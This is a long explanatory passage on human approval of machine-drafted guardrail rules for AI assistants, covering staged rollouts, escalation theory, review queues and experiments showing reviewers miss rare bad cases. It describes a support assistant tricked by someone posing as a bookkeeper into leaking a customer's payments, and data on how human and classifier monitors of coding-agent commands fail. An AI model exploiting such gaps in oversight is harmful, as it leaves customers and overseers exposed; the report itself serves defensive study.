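At Uber, the program that drafts policy changes cannot approve them, alter the labels on test examples or change the live policy. Each proposed change must first meet fixed limits on three collections of examples: clear-cut cases, attacks, and samples of live traffic. Pal and colleagues keep the examples that prompted a change out of these collections, so that a policy cannot pass by fitting the cases it was written for. Changes that pass go to independent human review. The new policy then runs without blocking anything, blocks in a limited rollout, and finally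 replaces the old one. If it performs badly at any stage, the old policy stays in place or is restored.

This staging limits the damage from a bad rule, and companies that released rules everywhere at once have suffered widespread outages. Uber also freezes a copy of the candidate before testing, so the version the reviewer approves is the one that runs. Pal and colleagues report that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of messages and wrongly allows fewer than 2%. The reviewers' contribution cannot be determined from those figures because they cover the whole process.

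Under Uber's policy, each agent has its own list of permitted requests, but all agents share a central list of attack patterns. An addition to the shared list protects every agent, but a mistake in it blocks legitimate requests to all of them. By the reasoning behind Google Cloud's tiers, a change to the shared list should have more approvers than a change to one agent's list.

### What applies while the flag waits

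Suppose the flag for the export rule arrives at 9 p.m. on Friday, and nobody with authority over the rule starts work until 9 a.m. on Monday. The company has to choose what applies for those 60 hours. The main options compare as follows, assuming 5,000 legitimate requests a day.

| Interim state | Effect on attackers | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | The bookkeeper's request still works | Nobody loses service |
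| Monitor-only | The request still works, but staff have a record of it | Nobody loses service |
| Temporary rule with an expiry date | The rule stops most known versions of the attack | About 375 people cannot get their data |

When a design requires approval first, there is usually no new rule in force while reviewers decide. At Uber, if a candidate fails, the previous policy stays in force. That is safe if the previous policy was sound, but the invented company's previous policy allowed the leak of a customer's payments. Every further leak over the weekend would be just as hard to undo, and the thief already knows that the request works.

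Monitoring without blocking provides better information for Monday's decision. It would replace the estimate from 1,000 sampled requests with a count from live traffic. If staff read the log before Monday, they could also warn a customer soon after a suspicious export. But the log would mix any thief's requests with those of about 375 customers. Pal and colleagues caution that a disagreement between a trial policy and the live one does not show which is wrong, so somebody has to examine the cases.

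A temporary rule closes most of the gap but inconveniences customers. Slater's rules can rewrite or flag a message as well as block it, so the temporary rule need not refuse people outright. The support assistant could accept export requests and hold them for a member of staff, and the 375 customers would then wait until Monday.

The company also has to decide what happens when a temporary rule expires. If the rule lapses, the gap reopens without anyone having judged that safe. If it renews automatically, it becomes a permanent rule that nobody approved. Few of these designs give rules expiry dates. KYA sets them only for recommendations, Omran and colleagues list automatic retirement of rules as a feature still missing, and Slater's collection of rules only grows.

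Another layer of defence can sometimes provide protection while a rule awaits approval. In Slater's system, a language model reads each reply before the user does. In a test, it caught all 200 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 8 of 200 harmless ones. This check can therefore stop some new attacks before a rule exists, but it adds about a second to every message that the rules let through, including all the harmless ones. It works for replies that are harmful whoever reads them, such as instructions for a crime. It would not help with the export, because a thief and the account holder would get the same reply.

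### What the reviewer should see

Meta's system for investigating infrastructure failures is a good model for a review request. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system uses a library of diagnostic procedures and proposes changes to them when its investigations repeatedly fall short. Software replays past incidents with the old and new versions of a procedure, giving both only the information available at the time. The procedure's owner then sees the exact change, the evidence that prompted it, the replay results and anything that got worse, and can approve, revise or reject the change.

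Owners accepted 90% of the proposals that reached them, but an approval rate does not measure how carefully they decided. Measured quality was 20% to 40% higher for procedures that had completed an update. Ghosh and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the updates improve later investigations, because few incidents followed the changes and the mix may have shifted. They say proof would require comparing old and new versions on incidents not used in the update. Diviner is also only a partial guide to security rules, since it advises engineers and does not block anyone. A poor export rule cuts off customers who have no say in it, rather than just wasting an engineer's time as a poor procedure does.

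For the export rule, a request on the same model could read as follows on Monday morning:

> We need your decision by noon today on whether the support assistant should refuse all requests for an account export. A temporary version of this rule has been in force since 21:00 on Friday and lapses at noon. On Friday the assistant sent a customer's name, address and two years of payments to somebody posing as the customer's bookkeeper. The rule needs your review because its test results were inconclusive. It stopped 19 of 20 recorded attacks (we require 18), but it also blocked 30 of 1,000 legitimate requests (we allow 10), all from customers who wanted their own data. We expect it to turn away about 150 customers a day. Since Friday it has stopped 381 messages, and nobody has yet checked how many came from thieves. It misses requests that do not mention an export, such as "everything you have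 on file". A narrower rule, for requests that mention a third party, affects very few customers but stops only 8 of the 20 attacks. The proposed rule tightens the policy, applies only to this assistant and replaces no existing rule. You can approve it, narrow it, refuse it or extend the temporary version by 48 hours, and you can switch it off at any time from this page. Permanent approval also needs the agreement of the head of customer support. If you refuse the rule, the original leak stays open unless you choose another remedy. The full rule, the blocked customers' messages and Friday's transcript, with personal details masked, are attached.

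The request includes the blocked messages because the percentage alone does not show who loses service. It also states what happens if nobody answers, so that a lack of reply does not decide the matter by accident.

Security staff can judge the attack, but customer support knows why people ask for exports, so permanent approval needs a signature from both. Security staff should still be able to impose a short block on their own. If every draft had failed, the request would have to begin with the fact that the leak is still open.

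### Change control and the EU AI Act

The best-known standard for approving changes to computer systems is NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Federal agencies must follow it, and many companies adopt it by choice. Control CM-3, which covers changes to a system's configuration, requires an organisation to decide which types of change it will control, review each proposed change of those types with explicit attention to security and privacy, and approve or reject it. The organisation must also record the decision, keep the records for a set period and name a body, such as a change board, to oversee the process.

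CM-3 applies to systems where a failure would have moderate or high impact. At both levels, the organisation must also test changes before completing them and include security and privacy representatives in the oversight body. At the high level, software must block changes until the required approvals arrive and highlight overdue proposals. KYA's pending status would meet the first of these software requirements, and highlighting overdue proposals would address the problem of flags left unread over a weekend.

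The standard does not clearly require a person to approve every machine-written rule, because the organisation chooses which types of change to control. It could control each rule individually, or it could control the rule-writing system, its validator and its limits, and treat the rules themselves as routine updates. SI-3, another control in the same catalogue, calls for malware protection to update automatically within the organisation's change policy. An automatic system like Slater's might therefore comply, provided somebody with authority had decided beforehand which rules could go live unreviewed. KYA's allowlist is one way to implement such a decision.

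Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight only of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems for purposes listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants or assessing credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Annex III also covers safety components of critical infrastructure, though the Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. A defence around an ordinary customer-service assistant will therefore usually fall outside Article 14. If the defence screens messages to a system that assesses loan applications, the oversight duty applies to that system, and a faulty rule could affect who gets a loan.

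Where the article applies, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires approval before each rule change. The requirement that two people confirm a result applies only to certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data.

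Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to AI used for the purposes listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, the article does not yet bind any company.

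## What theory says about when to escalate

NIST's catalogue leaves each organisation to decide which changes a person must review. One way to choose, drawn from decision theory, is to compare the expected loss from asking a person with the expected loss from letting the software decide alone. The result depends on how often proposals are harmful, how much harm each kind of mistake does, how many harmful rules the reviewer catches and how many flags are already waiting for review.

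### Why a good validator can raise mostly needless flags

Suppose a defence system drafts 1,000 proposals, 20 of them harmful. Its validator flags 90% of the harmful proposals and mistakenly flags 10% of the harmless ones. That makes 18 correct flags and 98 false ones. Only about 16% of the 116 flagged proposals need a person's attention, even though the validator classifies 90% of all proposals correctly. Harmless proposals outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so even a 10% error rate among them produces far more flags than the harmful proposals do.

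A more sensitive validator would barely help. Even if it flagged all 20 harmful proposals, precision would rise only to 17%. Reducing the share of harmless proposals it flags from 10% to 2% would help far more, leaving about 38 flags, 48% of them on harmful proposals.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so one record in 50,000 is evidence of an attack. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that never misses an intrusion can wrongly flag at most about one harmless record in 100,000. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms are real, and Axelsson expected everyone to ignore the alarms by then. The skew persists in measurements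 that Ndichu and colleagues cite from one large operation, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

Bad draft rules may be far more common than break-ins, though. Most activity on a network is innocent, but a language model can easily write bad rules most of the time. The experts in Di Filippo and colleagues' study judged that only 37.5% of the machine-written rules they reviewed were fit to deploy. If 625 of the 1,000 proposals were bad, the same validator would raise 600 flags, and 94% of them would be justified. A company therefore cannot take its base rate from research on security alerts. It has to estimate the rate by having somebody examine a random sample of its own proposals, including some that passed every test.

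### Deploy, discard or ask

Review can be worthwhile even when precision is low, because stopping 18 harmful rules may justify 98 needless reviews. The standard way to weigh the two is the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to decide. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for using it. In the simplest version, every error carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a smaller penalty, c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes, which is to decline whenever the probability of the first class lies between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the software decides alone only when it is more than 80% sure.

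For rule changes the two errors have different costs. Let p be the probability that a proposed rule is bad, meaning that it would do more harm than good. The following costs are invented, in euros: 5,000 for deploying a bad rule, 500 for discarding a good one and 50 for a review. Approving a good rule or discarding a bad one costs nothing extra. The expected costs of the three choices are then:

- Deploy: 5,000p
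- Discard: 500(1 − p)
- Ask a reviewer who is always right: 50

Asking a perfect reviewer is worthwhile when p is between 1% and 90%. Above 1%, the expected loss from deploying the change, 5,000p, is greater than the loss of 50 from asking. Below 90%, the expected loss from discarding it, 500(1 − p), is also greater than 50.

In the earlier example, each of the 116 flagged rules has about a 16% chance of being harmful. That is well inside the range, so the company should have people review all 116, even though most of the reviews will turn out to be unnecessary. Only two of the 884 unflagged rules, or 0.2%, are harmful, so the unflagged rules can go live without review.

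*A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) also gives formulas for working backwards from a pair of thresholds to the costs they imply. A company that deploys any rule with less than a 5% chance of being bad, and discards any rule with more than an 80% chance, acts as if a bad deployment cost as much as 20 reviews and a lost good rule as much as five. Managers who cannot put a price on a bad rule may still be able to judge whether those ratios look right.

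If no reviewer is available, the software has to choose between deploying the change and discarding it. The two options have the same expected cost when 5,000p = 500(1 − p), or p = 500/5,500 = 9.1%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) reaches the same threshold for security alerts by assuming that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm.

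Advice is also worth most at that 9.1% threshold, because both of the software's own options cost about 455 there. Referring a rule with an even chance of being bad is less valuable, since discarding it costs only 250. Treating "uncertain" as "close to 50%" is an easy mistake. Chowdhury and Tanvir add a safeguard that escalates every alert scored between 45% and 55%, whatever the threshold. At their costs, all of those alerts are already far above 9.1%, so the safeguard never changes a decision.

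A rejected proposal needs a separate calculation because there is no rule to approve. Escalation is worthwhile if a person is likely enough to close the gap by other means. If leaving the gap open would cost 500 euros, a 50-euro review is worth paying for when the reviewer has more than a 10% chance of finding a remedy. RuleAutoPilot and CAITLYN drop their failures without notifying anyone, which makes sense only if the chance is lower than that or leaving the gap open costs little.

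### A reviewer who misses most bad rules

Suppose the reviewer approves every good rule but catches only 13.6% of bad ones, the share of testers who refused a dangerous command in the Anthropic test mentioned earlier. The other 86.4% go live, so a review costs 50 + 0.864 × 5,000p, or 50 + 4,320p.

Asking is cheaper than deploying when 50 + 4,320p is less than 5,000p, which means p must be above about 7.4%. Asking is cheaper than discarding when 50 + 4,320p is less than 500 − 500p, which means p must be below about 9.3%. The range where asking is the cheapest option has shrunk from between 1% and 90% to about two percentage points, and within it a review saves at most about 12 euros.

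The table gives the same calculation for other catch rates, still assuming that the reviewer never refuses a good rule.

| Catch rate | Asking is worthwhile when p is between | Greatest saving per review (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% and 90% | 405 |
| 90% | 1.1% and 45% | 359 |
| 70% | 1.4% and 22.5% | 268 |
| 50% | 2% and 15% | 177 |
| 13.6% | 7.4% and 9.3% | 12 |

Below a catch rate of 11%, no value of p makes this reviewer worth consulting. As the catch rate falls, the upper limit changes much faster than the lower one, and it halves if the reviewer misses one bad rule in ten. A rule that is probably bad should be discarded, because sending it to a fallible reviewer gives it another chance to go live. With the weakest reviewer in the table, each of the 116 flagged rules would cost about 720 to review and 422 to discard, so the company would lose less by discarding them all, including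 the good ones.

Real reviewers also refuse good rules. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses a formula that accounts for both kinds of mistake. With the invented costs and a reviewer who judges both good and bad rules correctly 90% of the time, the range in which escalation is worthwhile runs from 2.2% to 42%.

Their own example is a model that predicts whether a river is too warm for salmon, where a missed warm day costs 100 times as much as a review. They also show that a reviewer must be more accurate than the model on the referred cases to raise the accuracy of the whole system. Because misses were so expensive, the system referred many days on which the model was probably right, and the model was right on 93% of the referred days. A reviewer with 90% accuracy made the combined decisions less accurate than the model alone, while one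 with 95% accuracy improved them. However, accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally, so a reviewer below 93% could still save money by catching the expensive misses.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every referral, but people are better at some cases than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed that software should learn which cases people handle better, an approach they named learning to defer. In their example, a model that is poor at recognising a rare, unpigmented form of skin cancer should still make the diagnosis, despite its uncertainty, if the doctor is even worse at recognising it. They proved that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

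In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) state that when all errors count equally, the ideal rule is to defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. No practical method can optimise that rule directly, so they devised a substitute training objective that leads to the same decisions given enough data and a flexible enough model. They use it to train the model and the deferral rule together, which lets the model specialise in the cases the expert handles badly.

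Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object to training the model together with the system that decides when to defer to experts. Joint training leaves the model weakest on the cases it would normally hand over, which is dangerous when the experts are away, as they may be when a rule is drafted late on a Friday.

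For rule review, the theory is most useful for deciding who should get the flag. If the doubt about the export rule is about what customers need, flagging it to the security team helps little, however uncertain the validator's result is.

Few companies could train such a system on their own rule changes. Training requires a set of past decisions with known right answers, and a team like Sangfor's sees too few threats to build one quickly. The published experiments rely heavily on simulated people and use pictures, offensive posts, X-rays and similar material.

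The basic theory also sends every case to the best expert, who would soon have more cases than they could review. Alves and colleagues limit how many cases each person receives and assign a whole batch at once to minimise the expected cost of errors. In a test with nine simulated fraud analysts, this reduced the cost by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods.

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) shows that the best way to assign cases under such limits is to subtract a shadow price from each person's or model's expected accuracy on a case and pick whoever scores highest. The shadow price reflects the other work that the person or model could be doing. In the invented example, if the reviewer's time is so scarce that the true price of a review is 150 rather than 50, a perfect reviewer should see only rules with p between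 3% and 70%. The rules no longer reviewed are those where a review saved least.

### Waiting times

A shadow price treats capacity as an average, but flags arrive in clumps. If one reviewer can clear ten a day and eight arrive, some flags still wait, because on some days twelve come in. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, analyse human review of AI output with a standard formula from queueing theory. It gives the average wait as the product of three factors:

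- congestion, which is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that is taken up
- variability, which equals 1 under the usual textbook assumption of many short reviews and a few long ones
- the average length of a review, here a tenth of a day

At eight flags a day, ρ is 0.8 and the congestion factor is 4, so the average wait is 0.4 days, or half a day including the review itself. At 9.5 flags a day, the congestion factor is 19 and the average wait is 1.9 days, or two days including the review. The total delay quadruples, although flags have risen by less than a fifth and the reviewer is still below full capacity. If the temporary export rule turns away 150 customers a day during the delay, the number affected per flag rises from 75 to 300.

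Needless flags add to this directly. If the system drafts 80 proposals a day, the original validator would send 9.3 flags a day, and each would wait an average of 1.4 days for a decision. The validator with 2% false flags would send three a day, and the wait would be about a seventh of a day.

Bad approvals also add to the workload. Bartolucci and Vivo count the time spent repairing an error as part of the review that let it through. If one in 20 of the eight daily flags comes back as an incident that occupies the reviewer for a full day, the average flag takes 0.15 days. Eight flags then create 1.2 days of work every day, and the backlog grows without limit. Reading faster would clear the queue only until the missed errors came back as incidents. Yet the model also implies that a sensible reviewer with a long queue will check less, because every minute spent on one item delays all the others.

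Fixed thresholds don't adjust to the backlog of cases awaiting review. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, criticise the common practice on social platforms of removing posts above one harm score, keeping those below another and reviewing the rest. The invented company treats its rules the same way. This practice gives reviewers more posts than they can handle on busy days and leaves them idle on quiet days, when they could be preventing some of the software's mistakes. They would send a post to a reviewer only if the expected loss avoided exceeds the delay it causes, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, their rule did substantially better than rules that don't factor in the queue.

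Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculate the exact burden of adding a case to the queue, which is the cost of the review plus the expected delay to every later case. In their tests, with language models answering mathematical and medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts could answer each question before the next arrived, but was essential when they could not. By that standard, Sangfor's team can ignore the queue, while a company that reviewed each of the 240 rules from Slater's experiment would have to account for it.

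They also address a problem with learning from reviews, which is that the system gets feedback only on the cases it refers. If a few early successes lead it to overestimate its accuracy on one type of case, it stops referring that type and never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. They propose that the system assume its accuracy is low until it has enough reviews. A company could likewise review every rule of a new kind for a while, then a random sample. Otherwise it would get no feedback on discarded rules, and only customer reports on live ones.

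### When more flags stop fewer bad rules

Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, so a long queue only causes delay. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) let accuracy change with workload in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their simulated expert's accuracy rises over the first few cases, peaks, and then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. In one example, it starts at 90%, reaches 100% and ends at 70%. A deferral system that tracked how many cases the expert had already seen was more accurate than systems that treated the expert's accuracy as constant.

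*Oversight Has a Capacity* uses a simpler curve. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, loses two percentage points of reliability with each one after that, and never falls below 20%. The following figures apply this curve to the 1,000 proposals, assuming that they all arrive in one day, that the reviewer's capacity is 25, and that harmful rules are spread evenly among the flags. The selective validator sends 38 flags, 18 of them for harmful rules. The reviewer's average reliability is 95%, which stops about 17 harmful rules. A more cautious validator flags all 20 harmful rules along with 98 harmless ones. Average reliability over these 118 flags falls to 50%, and the reviewer stops only about 10 harmful rules.

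The cautious validator sent the reviewer 11% more harmful rules but roughly halved the chance of catching each one. Extra flags backfire when they reduce the catch rate by a larger factor than they increase the number of harmful rules reviewed. If reliability fell by less than about 0.3 points per review, instead of two, the cautious validator would stop more harmful rules. Nobody has measured how quickly reliability falls for people who review rule changes.

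*Oversight Has a Capacity* reports a simulation using 125 actions by a coding agent. With a reviewer capacity of 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the guard escalated everything, compared with 42% when it escalated 64% of actions. The paper acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve. However, the results do not support keeping reviewers comfortably within their capacity. With a capacity of only 10, the safest setting still sent the reviewer about 80 of the 125 actions, because the guard was so poor at spotting danger that even a tired reviewer did better. An adversary may also benefit from overloaded reviewers.

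### Known costs, accurate probabilities and independent mistakes

All of these results depend on figures that a company may not have, most obviously the costs. If deploying a bad rule costs 50,000 instead of 5,000, the range in which the 13.6% reviewer is worth consulting moves from 7.4–9.3% to 0.7–1.0%, with no overlap between the two. An error in the cost estimate matters less with a perfect reviewer, because the lower limit falls from 1% to 0.1% and the upper limit stays at 90%.

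The harm from a wrong decision also differs between rules. Loosening and tightening a rule should have separate thresholds, because a bad loosening is harder to undo. Colleagues may also disagree about how much harm a given mistake would do. *Oversight Has a Capacity* had a language model label the 125 actions in the roles of three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe and the cautious one 45. Much of that disagreement was about how much risk to tolerate, and therefore about how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

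Yu and colleagues handle the problem by repeating their analysis with the cost of a miss set anywhere from 1 to 500 reviews. A company could do the same to see which decisions change. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids costs by limiting the share of each class that the software may refer. This is practical where staff time is the main constraint, but it doesn't establish whether the limits are sensible.

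The thresholds are also valid only if p matches the actual share of bad rules. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for each class do better. The probabilities only need to be accurate enough to place a rule on the correct side of each threshold, but the thresholds can be very close to zero or to each other. The scores from Amazon's judge were off by 17 points on average, so they can't reliably show whether a rule falls within a two-point range.

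In the salmon study, Yu and colleagues trained a second model to estimate when the first was wrong. It ranked risky days slightly better than the first model's own confidence did, but still led to higher costs, 0.567 per day against 0.416. For days that the first model called safe, the decision depended on whether the risk was above 1%, and the second model had to learn this from 1,195 days, of which about 98 contained errors. A company with few rule changes has far less data. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its "safe" rules are bad, it would need to check about 300 of them and find no bad ones. At Sangfor's rate of new threats, with one rule each, that would take more than three years.

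Finally, the calculations assume that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the validator's. Independence makes a second check more useful. If a second validator with the same error rates but independent mistakes checked the 116 flagged rules, it would flag about 26 of them, and 62% of those would matter. If it made the same mistakes as the first, it would flag all 116.

A human reviewer who works from the validator's report falls between these cases. Bad rules with clean test results are the most likely to mislead this reviewer, and they also have a low p. Suppose the reviewer catches 70% of bad rules overall but only 20% of those with clean results. A company that used the overall figure would send the reviewer any rule with p above 1.4%, but the correct limit for rules with clean results is 5%.

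## Controlled experiments on whether reviewers catch bad cases

Researchers cannot tell from approval logs how many bad cases reviewers miss, so they plant cases with known faults among harmless ones and count how many the reviewers catch. The main experiments tested whether people caught dangerous commands, faulty code, suspicious logins or cancers, not machine-written defence rules, so how far each result applies to rule review depends on how similar the work is.

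### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic published the largest experiment in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, a classifier decides which commands may run, instead of the user approving each one. To compare the two arrangements, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

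The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 of them (89%). Chance could shift either percentage by about two points.

Anthropic also counted the disagreements. The classifier alone stopped 800 commands, and the tester alone stopped six. The other two numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
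| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5% of those it let through. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it let through. People evidently tended to miss the commands that the classifier missed. Having a tester check everything the classifier allowed would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. Amazon uses a similar arrangement, in which engineers read only the rules that have passed every automated test.

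### How much repetition explains

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Under the invented costs for rule review, a reviewer must catch at least 11% of bad rules to be worth consulting, so testers with the late-session rate would not meet that threshold.

The decline looks like habituation, but it could also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the command. Testers who approve everything at a glance get through more prompts in an hour, so careless testers may have made up a larger share of those who reached 50 prompts.

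Repetition is the smaller part of the problem. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command. If habituation caused the whole decline in catches later in the session, removing it would have raised the overall catch rate from 13.6% to about 17%.

The setting may explain more, because the prompts interrupted the coding that the testers thought they were there to do, whereas a person who opens a rule-change flag is there to review it. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake in somebody else's test environment, and some may have guessed correctly that a destructive command would do no harm there. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The experiment can't separate these influences. Because each tester faced only one planted command, it also can't show whether people who miss a bad case are more careful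 with the next.

The comparison with the classifier has further weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product, and a high score for the classifier and a low score for people both supported its decision to change the default. The classifier targets commands that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and a "clearly dangerous" command is likely to be one of those. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands were stopped in the experiment, and a classifier that refused every command would have scored 100%.

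The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a team with as few cases as Sangfor's. It is a better estimate for a company that shows busy staff dozens of rule approvals at a time as pop-up prompts.

### When bad cases are common

Participants in Yan's experiment did much better. The 34 who had to allow or deny every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the user's request. They had no other work to do, the prompts described each action in ordinary language, and they made all 18 decisions in less than two and a half minutes on average. Bad cases were also common, making up seven of the 18, while Anthropic's testers met one in a session that could run past 50 prompts.

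The rate depended heavily on the action. Only four of the 34 refused the agent's unrequested call to an airport to confirm a flight, but 27 refused a public post saying that the user was travelling. Many of those who allowed the call probably thought it was a good idea, so their decision counts as a miss only by the study's definition. Rule review has the same ambiguity when colleagues disagree about how much risk to accept.

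Yan's experiment and Anthropic's differ in too many ways to show that rarity caused the gap. Psychologists have isolated the effect of rarity by asking people to search pictures for a target and varying how many of the pictures contain one. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) used pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

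Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found the same pattern in 20 young adults, who each searched 1,400 pictures of up to 18 objects for a tool. Half of the participants could take back their previous answer. Participants without this option missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 31% when only 2% did, compared with 4% and 10% for those who had it. Many of the extra misses were therefore slips, in which people pressed "no tool" too quickly and realised it a moment later.

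Answers in that task took less than three seconds on average, but haste does not seem to explain the whole effect. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, the effect remained even when people could correct their last answer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* also lists forcing people to answer more slowly among the remedies that failed to increase detection. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a rule may therefore still be affected.

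### What rarity does to a reviewer's threshold

When bad cases are rare, the main change is that people want more evidence before they object. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated sensitivity, or how well people can tell a target from its surroundings, from the decision threshold, or how sure people must be before they report one. When targets were rare, sensitivity stayed about the same, while the threshold rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices.

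The true average effect is probably smaller. Small studies tended to report the largest effects, a common sign that striking results were easier to publish. Fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with usable data. Still, the effects were very consistent in direction. A reviewer with a raised threshold would notice that the export rule blocks customers but would be more willing to accept it.

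The evidence closest to slow expert review comes from breast-cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists. They spread these over nine months so that only about 1% of all cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months after that phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in normal work, so the signs were visible to radiologists who expected to find cancer.

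The two readings differed in setting as well as rarity, because the second took place in a laboratory and could not affect anyone's treatment. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made the radiologists less careful. The false positive rate was also somewhat higher in the laboratory (27% against 20%), as it would be with a lower threshold, although chance could explain that difference.

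Not every medical study finds the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Evans and colleagues also cite a laboratory study in which rarity did not change radiologists' ability to distinguish diseased from healthy cases. The radiologists could still have raised their threshold for calling a case diseased, and a re-analysis of the same data found a shift in their confidence.

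Rarity also had an effect in a security experiment, in which participants did a simulated clerical job and handled 300 emails. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails. They were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, although each participant at that rate would have seen only about three. The researchers describe a paradox in which using software to remove more attacks makes people worse at catching the rest.

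Whether this happens in rule review depends on which rules reach the reviewer. Amazon's engineers see the rules that have passed every test, so better tests make bad rules rarer in their queue. The invented company sends its reviewers only the doubtful rules. A better validator mostly removes harmless rules from that queue, so harmful ones make up a larger share of it. If rule reviewers respond to rarity as radiologists do, these improvements would make Amazon's reviewers less inclined to object to a rule and the invented company's more inclined.

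A particular kind of fault can be rare even when bad cases in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game with 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The underlying study, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found a roughly logarithmic relationship, so each tenfold drop in frequency reduced detection by a similar number of percentage points. A reviewer who turns down over-broad rules every week could likewise overlook the first rule that exempts an attacker's address.

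There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect in rule review. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, and rule reviewers seldom learn this quickly, if at all. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and widen their idea of what counts as bad as bad cases become scarce. A rule reviewer who did that would start refusing harmless rules. Bad machine-written rules may also not be rare, since Di Filippo's experts rejected most of the machine-written rules they saw. The effect should have the same direction when nearly every rule in the queue is good, but the percentages will probably differ from those measured with pictures.

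### Needless flags in short experiments

A high share of false alarms means a low share of real ones. Unlike in visual search, a machine has already flagged each case as suspicious, and people may learn to distrust its alarms.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) used simulated login alarms to test how the share of false alarms affects reviewers. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) describes the materials. Each alarm reported logins to one account from two distant cities, for example from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. The cause could be a thief, or an employee whose connection ran through a server abroad. The 51 participants had a written guide to telling the two causes apart, and each decided whether to escalate 50 alarms. For 25 participants, 25 alarms were real and 25 were false. For the other 26, seven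 were real and 43 were false. There was no time limit, and the median participant took 15.6 minutes, or about 19 seconds per alarm.

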